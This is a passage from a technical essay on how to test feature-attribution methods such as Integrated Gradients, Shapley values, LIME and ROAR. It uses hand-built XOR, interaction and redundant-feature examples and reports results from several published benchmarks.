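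The drawback of this design is that the network responds fully to a red value of 127 and not at all to 126 or 128, which no trained network is likely to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. They also built a version that reacts erratically to any color outside the planned set, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

*XAI-Units* tests methods on both hand-set and trained networks. Its AND and OR tests have ten true-or-false inputs. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature (the switch) selects one of two weights for a continuous feature, as a credit model might weigh salary differently for old and young applicants. In the conflict test, a second feature cancels the effect of the first. The table gives the mean squared error against the key over 1,000 inputs, averaged over five trials, with the hand-set network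 first. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features, while KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model, as LIME does.

| Method | AND | OR | Interaction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.094 / 0.066 | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
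| Shapley sampling | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.064 / 0.072 | 0.064 / 0.063 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |

Some of these numbers reflect how the network was built. On OR, gradient times input did about 50 times worse on the hand-set network than on the trained one, although both compute almost the same outputs. The data contain only true and false, so the OR rule does not determine the slopes between those values, and gradient methods depend on those slopes. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them comes from estimation error, presumably because KernelSHAP used too few samples.

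The interaction and conflict columns depend even more on the key. Suppose a continuous feature has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. If the feature's value is 2 and the switch is on, the output is 6. The key resets the continuous feature to zero first, which removes the whole output, so it assigns 6 to that feature and 0 to the switch. Shapley values average over both orders and assign 4 to the feature and 2 to the switch, which the benchmark counts as an error.

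The key for the conflict test comes from resetting the features in the opposite order from the interaction test. If the continuous feature would add 1 and the second feature cancels it, their correct scores are 1 and −1. Shapley values are ½ and −½, and the gradient methods give zero to both in the hand-set network. With the order from the interaction test, the correct scores would both be zero, and the gradient methods would pass. The tests show that the methods differ on interactions, but which method scores best depends on the reset order, which the rule does not specify. A key that listed only the decisive inputs would avoid this dependence.

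A tester can use networks with hand-set weights to show that a method can fail on a known function. To find out whether it fails on the functions that training produces, the tester also needs to train networks and check them.

### Checking a model by intervening on its inputs

The most direct check is to change only one input and watch the output. In the XOR example, flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ should reverse the answer in every row, and flipping any of the six noise inputs should never change it. A model that answers all 256 rows correctly passes automatically, because each flipped row is also in the data. The tester should still look at the output probabilities, because the methods explain those. If flipping a noise input moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, that input should get a little credit.

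The check is more extensive in larger tasks. Kim and colleagues test each SMERF network on new images from every combination, then compare images that differ in a single shape. They repeat this for all subsets of the shapes.

The altered inputs should look like the training data. Yang and Kim checked BAM partly by painting the scene gray, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may fail on such an image because its training data had none like it. Cutting out an object, such as a dog, can also leave a hole whose shape still reveals what was there. SMERF avoids both problems because an image without a box is an ordinary training image.

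Redundant copies are an exception. They always agree in the data, so flipping one creates a row that never occurs there. The tester still needs that row, because it is the only way to find out which copy the model uses. It makes sense to flip the copies together first, to confirm the rule, and then one at a time.

### Settings that decide whether a method passes

An unsuitable setting can make a sound method fail. The images in AttributionLab have a very dark gray background, with red, green and blue values of 20. Integrated Gradients and single-feature removal both failed the test with a black baseline and passed with the true background color as the baseline. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into regions. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. *XAI-Units* traced a large DeepLIFT error to a normalization step in a popular software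 library, and correcting that step reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

In binary tasks, a method that measures change from a baseline of zeros assigns zero attribution to any input whose value is 0, even if that input is decisive. The tester can avoid this by scoring only rows in which both decisive inputs differ from the baseline, or can repeat the run with several baselines.

### Scoring against noise inputs and chance

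A simple score compares the lowest-scored decisive input with the highest-scored noise input:

$$m = \min_{i \in D} |a_i| - \max_{j \in N} |a_j|$$

$D$ is the set of decisive inputs and $N$ the set of noise inputs. We take absolute values because a decisive input may lower the output. If $m$ is positive, every decisive input ranks above every noise input.

Many benchmarks instead report the share of credit that falls on decisive inputs, which can hide a missed input. Suppose a method scores $x_1$ at 0.9, $x_2$ at 0.1, one noise input at 0.2 and the others at zero. The decisive inputs get 83% of the credit, but $m$ is −0.1, and someone who trusted the top two scores would name the wrong pair.

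The tester should compare either score with chance. Eight inputs contain 28 possible pairs, so a random ranking puts the two decisive inputs first in 1 of 28 cases, or 3.6%. Ties should count as failures. Otherwise a method that gives every input zero could pass just because the software lists $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. Rows explained from a single model are not independent trials, since one quirk of the model can affect them all, so the tester should train several models. With one row from each of three models, random rankings would have a 1 in 21,952 chance of passing on all three.

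When a test measures the share of credit given to the decisive region, the chance level is that region's share of the input. In the bird experiments, SHAP put 69% of its credit on the planted artifacts, which covered 40% of the image on average. For blurred regions, the share was 47%, compared with a chance level of 36%. Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, the internal weights with which many language models combine words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which was possible only by using the articles because the labels were random. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

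For images, random scores are too weak a baseline. An edge detector highlights the outlines of objects without access to the model, so an attribution method that does no better than an edge detector may only be finding objects. Kim and colleagues include an edge detector among their controls.

Averages can also hide failures. Kim and colleagues counted a method as successful if more than half of its credit fell on the relevant shapes. When the rule involved a single shape, most methods succeeded on average, though their scores fell as irrelevant shapes appeared in the image. When the rule combined shapes, only one method succeeded for every combination of relevant and irrelevant shapes, and it did so on only one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted almost every shape under every rule, so a user could not have told which rule the network followed.

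### Why removal and retraining scores mislead

Most datasets have no known correct attributions to compare against, so researchers often score a method by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's performance falls. A planted task shows how this scoring can go wrong.

If the model computes OR and both inputs are true, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues note that a deletion score then counts whichever input is deleted first as useless. Deletion also creates inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. In AttributionLab, where the correct ranking of methods is known, the ranking from a deletion score had a correlation of 0.61 with the correct one. The correlation fell to 0.47 when the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colors. For a score based on inserting pixels instead, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

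In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining the network so that it isn't tested on images unlike those it learned from. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average color, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 76.7% with intact images. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, it was 0.5% for the original network and 63.5% for a retrained one, so most of the original network's drop came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images.

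Retraining after deleting inputs, as ROAR does, gives misleading scores when features are redundant. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the target equals $x_1$, and the model uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. If $x_1$ is deleted and the model retrained, the new model can use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution scores no better than one that picked a noise input. An attribution that splits the credit between the copies scores higher, even though the original model doesn't use $x_2$, because deleting its top two inputs removes both copies and the new model can't predict the target.

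Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is deleted, and recommend measuring it at several levels of deletion. A sudden drop can reveal that a group of redundant features exists. But measuring at several levels doesn't ensure that the correct attribution scores well. That attribution ties $x_2$ with the noise inputs, so the point at which accuracy drops depends on how the tie is broken.

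ROAR also gives better scores when the deleted region is compact. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are partly redundant, so a network can reconstruct scattered gaps but not a large hole. Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted region more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though it adds no information about the model.

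The deleted region, or mask, can itself reveal the target. Suppose a method scores $x_1$ slightly higher when the XOR is true and $x_2$ slightly higher when it is false. After the tester deletes the top-ranked input from each example, the value of the remaining input carries no information about the target, but a retrained model can tell the target from which input is missing. The model reaches 100% accuracy, so the method gets the worst possible score even though it correctly ranked both decisive inputs above the noise.

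Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how this affects the score. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the input after deletion. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The score should depend only on the first term on the right, the information in the remaining values. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third cancels it only if the altered image does not reveal the mask. A fixed fill color makes the mask visible. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, with no pixel values, and it correctly classified almost 80% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A network given the full images classified 85% correctly.

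*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the top-ranked features can predict the target better than the full input does only if the method uses the class label to compute its scores. This result offers little protection against leakage in the XOR example, because the full input already determines the target, so the mask can reveal the target completely without predicting it better than the full input does. Planting a feature offers more protection. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger that makes the model output a chosen class, and argues that the leak is negligible because the clean image carries no extra information about that class.

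For ordinary images, Rong and colleagues proposed remove and debias (ROAD), which fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, without retraining the model. With a fixed fill color and retraining, the ranking of methods from deleting the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from deleting the least important first (correlation −0.01). ROAD's fill raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Researchers still use ROAD to guard against leaks, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

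ROAD makes the mask harder to see but does not solve redundancy. If a deleted pixel has a near-copy beside it, the average restores much of what the deletion removed. ROAD also still favors compact regions. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

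## Testing exclusive-or and other interactions

In an XOR, the two inputs together determine the output, but neither carries any information about it alone. This makes XOR hard for methods that score each input separately. Some of these methods fail on every row of the truth table. Shapley values either fail on every row or pass on every row, depending on what replaces the missing inputs.

### Exclusive-or by hand

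Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips and let the target be their XOR. The average target is ½ whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, and likewise for $x_2$, so the least-squares linear fit to the four rows is the constant ½, with both slopes zero. If LIME explains the row (1,1) by switching features to 0 and gives every altered input the same weight, it also scores both features zero, even though together they determine the target.

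Gradient methods also need values between 0 and 1. The simplest function that matches XOR on the four rows is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on two of the rows. A noise input would score zero throughout.

| Method | Scores at (1,0) | Scores at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Single-feature removal, baseline (0,0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
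| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value, baseline (0,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value, marginal replacement | (¼, ¼) | (−¼, −¼) |

The attributions at (1,1) are zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. For the Shapley value, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding it after $x_2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the average contribution is 0. For Integrated Gradients, both features equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the slope for $x_1$ is $1 - 2\alpha$. The output rises to ½ at the midpoint and then returns to 0, and the positive slopes in the first half cancel the negative slopes in the second.

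Completeness makes this worse because it requires the scores to add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, which is 0. If the noise inputs score zero, the decisive inputs must either score zero or have opposite scores, depending on how the function behaves between the rows. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2^2$ matches $f$ on all four rows, but its Integrated Gradients scores at (1,1) are (⅓, −⅓). So two networks could agree on every possible input and still get different attributions.

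At (1,0), $x_2$ scores zero under the first four methods because it equals its baseline value. The usual fix is to score only rows where both decisive inputs differ from the baseline. That leaves only (1,1), where each input's positive and negative contributions cancel under Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. So with the baseline (0,0), neither method ranks both decisive inputs above a noise input on any of the four rows.

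Marginal replacement solves the problem. The expected output is ½ whether neither input or only one is known, so it changes only when the second input becomes known. At (1,0) it then rises by ½, and since each input comes second in one of the two orders, each scores ¼. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this version of the Shapley value as an average over baselines drawn at random from the data, and this averaging is why it works here. At (1,1) the four baselines give scores of (0,0), (0,−1), (−1,0) and (0,0), which average to (−¼, −¼). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores on $f$ if its baseline is the midpoint (½, ½).

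One score per feature can therefore show which inputs an XOR uses, but not that the rule is an XOR. For example, the additive function $½ + ½x_1 - ½x_2$ also outputs 1 at (1,0) and has the same Shapley values there, (¼, ¼), under marginal replacement.

### A small change that moves all the credit

The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is a graded version of AND, since its output is high only when both inputs are high. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0.9), the output is 0.9, and $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the straight path between them. The slope is therefore 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_1$, and Integrated Gradients gives the scores (0, 0.9). Raising $x_2$ to 1.1 makes $x_1$ the smaller input along the whole path, so the scores become (1, 0). All the credit moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although the output rises by only 0.1.

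The Shapley value changes much less. Neither input raises the output without the other, so whichever is added second gets credit for the whole output. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.45 at (1, 0.9) and 0.5 at (1, 1.1).

I don't think either answer is wrong.

Integrated Gradients identifies the bottleneck, the input that would have to rise for the output to rise. The Shapley value reflects that removing either input would bring the output to zero. But a score of zero for $x_1$ does not mean that the model ignores it.

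### Effects that cancel inside a network

Cancellation also happens when one input suppresses another. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain ($x_1$) raises the risk, but pain that worsens with breathing ($x_2$) points to a cause other than the heart. A single unit can represent this as

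$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$$

When both symptoms are present, the output is 0, and it stays at 0 with zero slope along the straight line from the baseline (0,0) to that input. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients therefore both give (0,0), which a doctor would take to mean that the model had used neither symptom. Single-feature removal gives $x_2$ a score of −0.9 but gives chest pain, $x_1$, a score of 0, because removing it leaves the output at 0. The Shapley value gives both symptoms nonzero scores, 0.45 for $x_1$ and −0.45 for $x_2$.

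Dejl and colleagues define two sets of features as conflicting if one set at least partly reverses the change in output that the other causes. In the multilayer perceptrons they examined, which are plain networks of fully connected layers, an average of 49% of neurons took part in conflicts that gradient methods neglect. This is a share of neurons rather than features, and a feature hidden at one neuron may still get credit through another. In the *XAI-Units* conflict test, gradient methods did better on trained networks than on hand-set ones. *XAI-Units* suggests that this may be because training spreads a conflict over many neurons, so that fewer of the relevant slopes are zero.

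Dejl and colleagues propose a remedy called CAFE, which keeps separate positive and negative scores for each feature instead of adding them up. At its most sensitive setting, it gives the chest pain 0.9 and the breathing symptom −0.9. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas sampling Shapley values takes many runs. Keeping separate scores would also help distinguish the XOR inputs from a noise input at (1,1). Each XOR input's Shapley value there is 0 because +½ and −½ cancel, while a noise input's positive and negative parts are both 0.

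### Twenty-one logical datasets

Hand calculations show how attribution methods can fail on a known function, and *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) measures how often they fail on trained networks. In its ANDOR datasets, groups of inputs feed into AND, OR and XOR gates, alone or in combination, and a final gate combines the results. Each dataset also has a group of noise inputs. Seven layouts and three choices of final gate make 21 datasets.

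They generated every possible combination of inputs, trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and compared 14 attribution methods. Some methods work on only one of the two architectures. The experiments produced 404,880 trained networks, including those retrained to score each method. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those, tested on rows held out from training.

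Their main measure is the share of rows in which an input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring noise input. The first column of the table gives this share, averaged over the two classes so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The other columns concern information that leaks through masks. Feature permutation works like permutation importance, and SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley scores for groups of features as well as single ones.

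| Method | Rows with a needed input below noise | Unexplained accuracy after masking | The same, allowing for educated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 22 points | 14 points |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 36 points | 17 points |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 40 points | 4 points |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 39 points | 17 points |
| Attention | 48% | 29 points | 13 points |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 37 points | 20 points |

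Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods, and the highest rate was 53%. A negative score can mean that an input is irrelevant or that it is evidence against the answer, so Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of reading negative scores (unchanged, as zero, or as absolute values). For each method, they kept the reading that gave the lowest failure rate, so the rates favor the methods in this respect.

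The measure is strict in another respect. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that even a perfectly accurate network's output can shift slightly with a noise input, which should then get a small score. This matters most when a decisive input's effects cancel, because its score is then near zero and even a trivial noise score exceeds it. Some of the failures may therefore accurately reflect an imperfect model, but that hardly justifies missing a needed input in half the rows.

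All the methods performed poorly on datasets with XOR gates. On the datasets made only of XOR gates, feature permutation had the best average rank across all the study's measures, Integrated Gradients came second and KernelSHAP tenth. The hand calculation suggests that KernelSHAP ranked lower because Shapley values average changes in opposite directions, which can cancel out. A method that changes one input at a time avoids this cancellation because changing either input of a two-input XOR always reverses the answer.

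Schwenke and Atzmueller tested for leaks by masking every input that scored no higher than the best noise input and retraining a network on what was left. They used truth tables to calculate the highest accuracy possible from the remaining values alone. Any accuracy above that limit had to come from other information, such as the pattern of masked inputs. The retrained network exceeded the limit by 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and 39 for KernelSHAP. Part of this gap came from legitimate guessing, since an AND gate with two masked inputs, for instance, is more likely to output "false". Allowing for such guesses reduced the gap to 4 points for feature permutation but only to 14 for Integrated Gradients.

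Some rows had identical decisive inputs after masking, but the retrained network put them in different classes. It could only have distinguished them by their noise inputs, so the attribution scores carried information about the answer where a reader would not look for it. This happened in 11% of cases for Integrated Gradients, 6% for KernelSHAP and 31% for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

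Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR is rare in practice, because recognising an object in a picture mostly means finding some combination of parts in one of many possible places, which is closer to AND and OR. On the datasets that mixed AND with OR, Integrated Gradients ranked first and KernelSHAP second. Interactions like XOR may be more common in language, since "not" reverses the meaning of the word that follows it. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect. A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, relying on negative pairs such as "movie" and "bad".

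### Bright and dark shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), an earlier benchmark, planted XOR in images. It placed two four-block shapes, a T and an L, at fixed positions in 64-by-64 pixel images. Each shape was either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The label was 0 if both were brighter or both were darker, and 1 if they differed, with all four combinations equally common. The background was either independent noise at every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other, or a photograph.

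The networks classified at least 99.9% of the XOR images correctly. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that ignored the model: random scores, the image itself and the output of two edge detectors. They measured how far the credit would have to move across the image to land on the shapes. On XOR images with smoothed backgrounds, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, beat nearly every attribution method.

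The methods did badly on this test, but the result isn't mainly about XOR. The Laplace filter did just as well on a task in which a single shape could appear anywhere. The filter detects edges, so it is well suited to finding a fairly sharp shape on a smooth background. The cancellation at (1,1) also need not occur here, because the usual baseline, an image of zeros, lies midway between bright and dark, like the baseline (½, ½) in the hand calculation. Clark and colleagues attribute the poor scores mainly to suppressors, background pixels that help the network subtract noise from the shapes.

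Later work reused the images to test remedies for that problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses them, including those from the XOR task, to test a way to reduce the credit given to irrelevant pixels. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* reruns the original pipeline to test whether whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels before training, brings the attributions closer to the shapes.

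### Scores for pairs

A natural reply to these failures is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. The basic quantity is the pairwise difference:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The difference $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ measures how much the effect of $x_1$ changes when $x_2$ is switched on. For XOR it is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$, because $x_1$ raises the output by 1 when $x_2$ is off and lowers it by 1 when $x_2$ is on. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for any additive function. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) explains geometrically that the difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through the outputs at all four corners. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ and 0 as the off value for both inputs, the difference goes from 0.9 to 1 as $x_2$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, without the jump seen in Integrated Gradients.

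A pair score still depends on the baseline. At (1,0) with baseline (0,0), $x_2$ already equals its baseline value, so two of the four corners coincide with the other two and the difference is 0. With marginal replacement, the difference is ½ at (1,0) and −½ at (1,1).

When there are other features, the difference also depends on which of them are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities, just as the Shapley value does for single features:

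$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \big]$$

The index doesn't satisfy completeness. Variants such as the Shapley–Taylor index and k-SII restore it by adjusting the scores. For XOR at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), they give 1 to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and −2 to the pair. The scores still sum to 0, but they now show the two individual effects and the interaction that cancels them.

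Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, gets pair scores from slopes. An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time and ask how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta$$

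For XOR at (1,1), the second derivative is −2 everywhere and the integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are both −½. Each feature's own score is ½, and the four scores add up to 0. At (0,0) all four are zero. Integrated Hessians therefore distinguishes two rows to which Integrated Gradients gives identical scores. However, it assigns a total of −1 to the interaction in XOR, while the Shapley indices assign −2. Even for the pure product $x_1x_2$, it assigns half the credit to the features separately.

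It also fails on unmodified ReLU networks. These are made of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve, SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

The network needs no retraining. With a larger $\beta$, the smoothed network follows the original more closely but needs more gradient calculations. The choice of $\beta$ can also change the interaction score. For example, if we write $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and smooth it, the score at (1, 0.9) shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows, although the pairwise difference in the original function is 0.9.

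Tsang and colleagues object more fundamentally that the strength of an interaction is not the same as its contribution to the output. In a review containing "bad" and "awful", the two words together lower the sentiment score by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their pairwise difference is positive, which will confuse readers. Tsang and colleagues propose switching on only the pair and measuring how far the output moves from the baseline. This gives a sensible negative score for "bad" and "awful", but for XOR at (1,1) it gives $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 0$, so the interaction is missed again. Readers therefore need both numbers, and even the pairwise difference does not identify the rule, since an OR and an AND can have the same score on different rows.

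### The cost of pair scores and how well they work

The number of model runs needed to measure the pairwise difference in a single context grows with the square of the number of features, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 500 form 124,750. The exact Shapley interaction index also requires measuring each pair with every subset of the other features, which soon becomes impossible. Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. They estimated that with 500 features, even a rough version of the index using 200 samples would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few features but more practical with many, because graphics processors can calculate the second derivatives in parallel.

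On small problems, pair scores find the planted pairs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* tests them on functions of eight features, including an XOR, a three-way product and a product that a third feature switches on and off. When the model was the true function, the planted pairs got the highest k-SII scores on every row. With random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy data, an average of 94% to 95% of the top-scoring pairs were planted. Scoring all the pairs for one row took 0.09 to 1.8 seconds. A version of the index designed for tree models took 0.01 to 0.26 seconds and found 91%.

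Friedman's H, an older statistic that measures interactions over a whole dataset, did far worse on some models. Its precision was 100% for random forests but only 54% for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks.

Tsang and colleagues used a harder test with 40 features, in which one function contained two AND rules over 20 features each. They measured how well each method ranked pairs from the same rule above other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index both scored 0.50. The exact Shapley interaction index would separate the pairs perfectly. Two features in the same rule interact only when the other 18 are present, and that case carries one nineteenth of the weight in the average. The exact index is therefore about 0.1 or more for every pair from the same rule and 0 for every other pair. The low score probably comes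 from the approximation, which must estimate a small average from samples that are mostly zero.

ArchDetect, the paper's own detector, scored 1.0. It squares the pairwise difference and averages it over just two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them at the baseline. When all the other features are present, only the tested pair is still needed to satisfy the AND rule, so the interaction is easy to detect. Using only these two contexts assumes that no important interaction requires a particular mixture of present and absent features, and the test functions fit that assumption.

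The handling of the scores also affects the SHAP-IQ result in the ANDOR study. To compare SHAP-IQ with methods that score single inputs, Schwenke and Atzmueller kept only the largest score in each input's row of pairs. This step can discard a strongly negative pair score, such as the −2 of an XOR.

### Exclusive-or with more than two inputs

Pair scores fail on three-input XOR just as single-feature scores fail on two-input XOR. XOR of $n$ inputs is true when an odd number of them are true. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs still faces even odds, so no group of fewer than $n$ inputs carries any information about the answer. Likewise, if we fit a least-squares model to three-input XOR with a term for every feature and every pair, measuring each feature from its average, the coefficients on those terms are all zero and the best prediction is still ½.

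The Shapley interaction index can also be zero. At (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the pairwise difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −2 when $x_3$ is absent and +2 when it is present. The index weights these differences equally, so they cancel, just as the effects of a single input did in the two-input case. ArchDetect avoids this by squaring the differences before averaging them.

To describe the rule we need the $n$-way difference, which extends the pairwise one:

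$$\Delta_N = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{n - |T|} f(T)$$

Here $f(T)$ is the output when the inputs in $T$ are 1 and the rest are 0. The result is 4 for three-input XOR, and its absolute value is $2^{n-1}$ for $n$-input XOR. But calculating it for one group of $n$ inputs takes $2^n$ runs of the model, and the tester may not know which group to try. Among 20 features there are 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten.

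Schwenke and Atzmueller likewise conclude that explaining an XOR of $n$ inputs requires $n$-way scores. Their gates are somewhat easier to explain because they define XOR as true when exactly one input is true. With three inputs, learning that one of them is true lowers the probability of a true output from 3/8 to 1/4, so single inputs carry some information.

Finding the decisive inputs takes far fewer model runs than finding the rule. Flipping any one input of an XOR reverses its output, however many inputs it has, so a tester with 20 binary features can identify all the decisive ones in 21 runs, one on the original input and one with each feature flipped.

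## Testing redundant copies of a decisive feature

Flipping one input at a time finds every input of an XOR, but it can miss both copies of a decisive feature because the model can still get the answer from the copy that wasn't flipped.

### Four models that agree on all the data

The smallest test uses one fair bit, $z$, recorded twice as $x_1$ and $x_2$. The target is $z$. Four models predict it perfectly: $x_1$, $x_2$, their average and their maximum. They differ only when the copies disagree, which never happens in the data. At $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, they output 1, 0, ½ and 1. That difference would matter if the copies were two sensors and one broke.

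The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $z = 1$. Single-feature removal uses a baseline of 0, and refit removal gives a score for the whole dataset.

| Model | Shapley value, marginal replacement | Shapley value, conditional replacement | Single-feature removal | Refit removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
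| Average | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Maximum | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Conditional replacement gives the same scores for all four models because it only runs them on rows that occur in the data, where they agree. The first copy added reveals $z$ and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, $x_2$ gets 0.25 even in the model that ignores it. Marginal replacement gives an ignored copy zero, but it gives the same scores whether the model takes the average of the copies or their maximum. Sarpong and Commey treat the two scores as answers to different questions, with the marginal score about forcing a feature to another value and the conditional score about observing it.

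When $z = 1$ and the baseline is 0, single-feature removal gives both copies zero for the maximum, since either copy alone keeps the output at 1. The same effect can hide backup components inside a neural network. When $z = 0$ and the baseline is 1, replacing either copy moves the output from 0 to 1. Each copy then scores −1, so the scores sum to −2, twice the actual difference from the baseline. Tests should therefore include rows with both values of $z$. Permutation importance automatically uses both and gives each copy an importance of 0.25 in squared error.

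Removing one copy and refitting the model gives zero attribution everywhere, because the new model can learn $z$ from the remaining copy. Near-copies have almost the same effect, as Raskutti and colleagues found with their redundant pairs.

Features that a model ignores also get credit on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement still gave the other seven nonzero scores. Continuous measurements make this worse. If no two patients share an exact value for any feature, any one measurement identifies the patient, so every feature acts as a copy of every other and they all get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting nearby values as matches, but the scores changed with the definition of "nearby", and they found no clear way to choose a definition.

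### Extra copies dilute the credit

Suppose the target is $0.6z + 0.4w$, where $z$ and $w$ are independent fair bits, and the data contain four copies of $z$. When both bits are 1, learning $z$ raises the expected output by 0.3 and learning $w$ raises it by 0.2. With conditional replacement, the first copy of $z$ in each feature ordering gets the whole 0.3. Each copy is first among the four in a quarter of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.075. The weaker signal, $w$, still scores 0.2 and ranks first. Two copies would be enough to change the ranking, since each would score 0.15.

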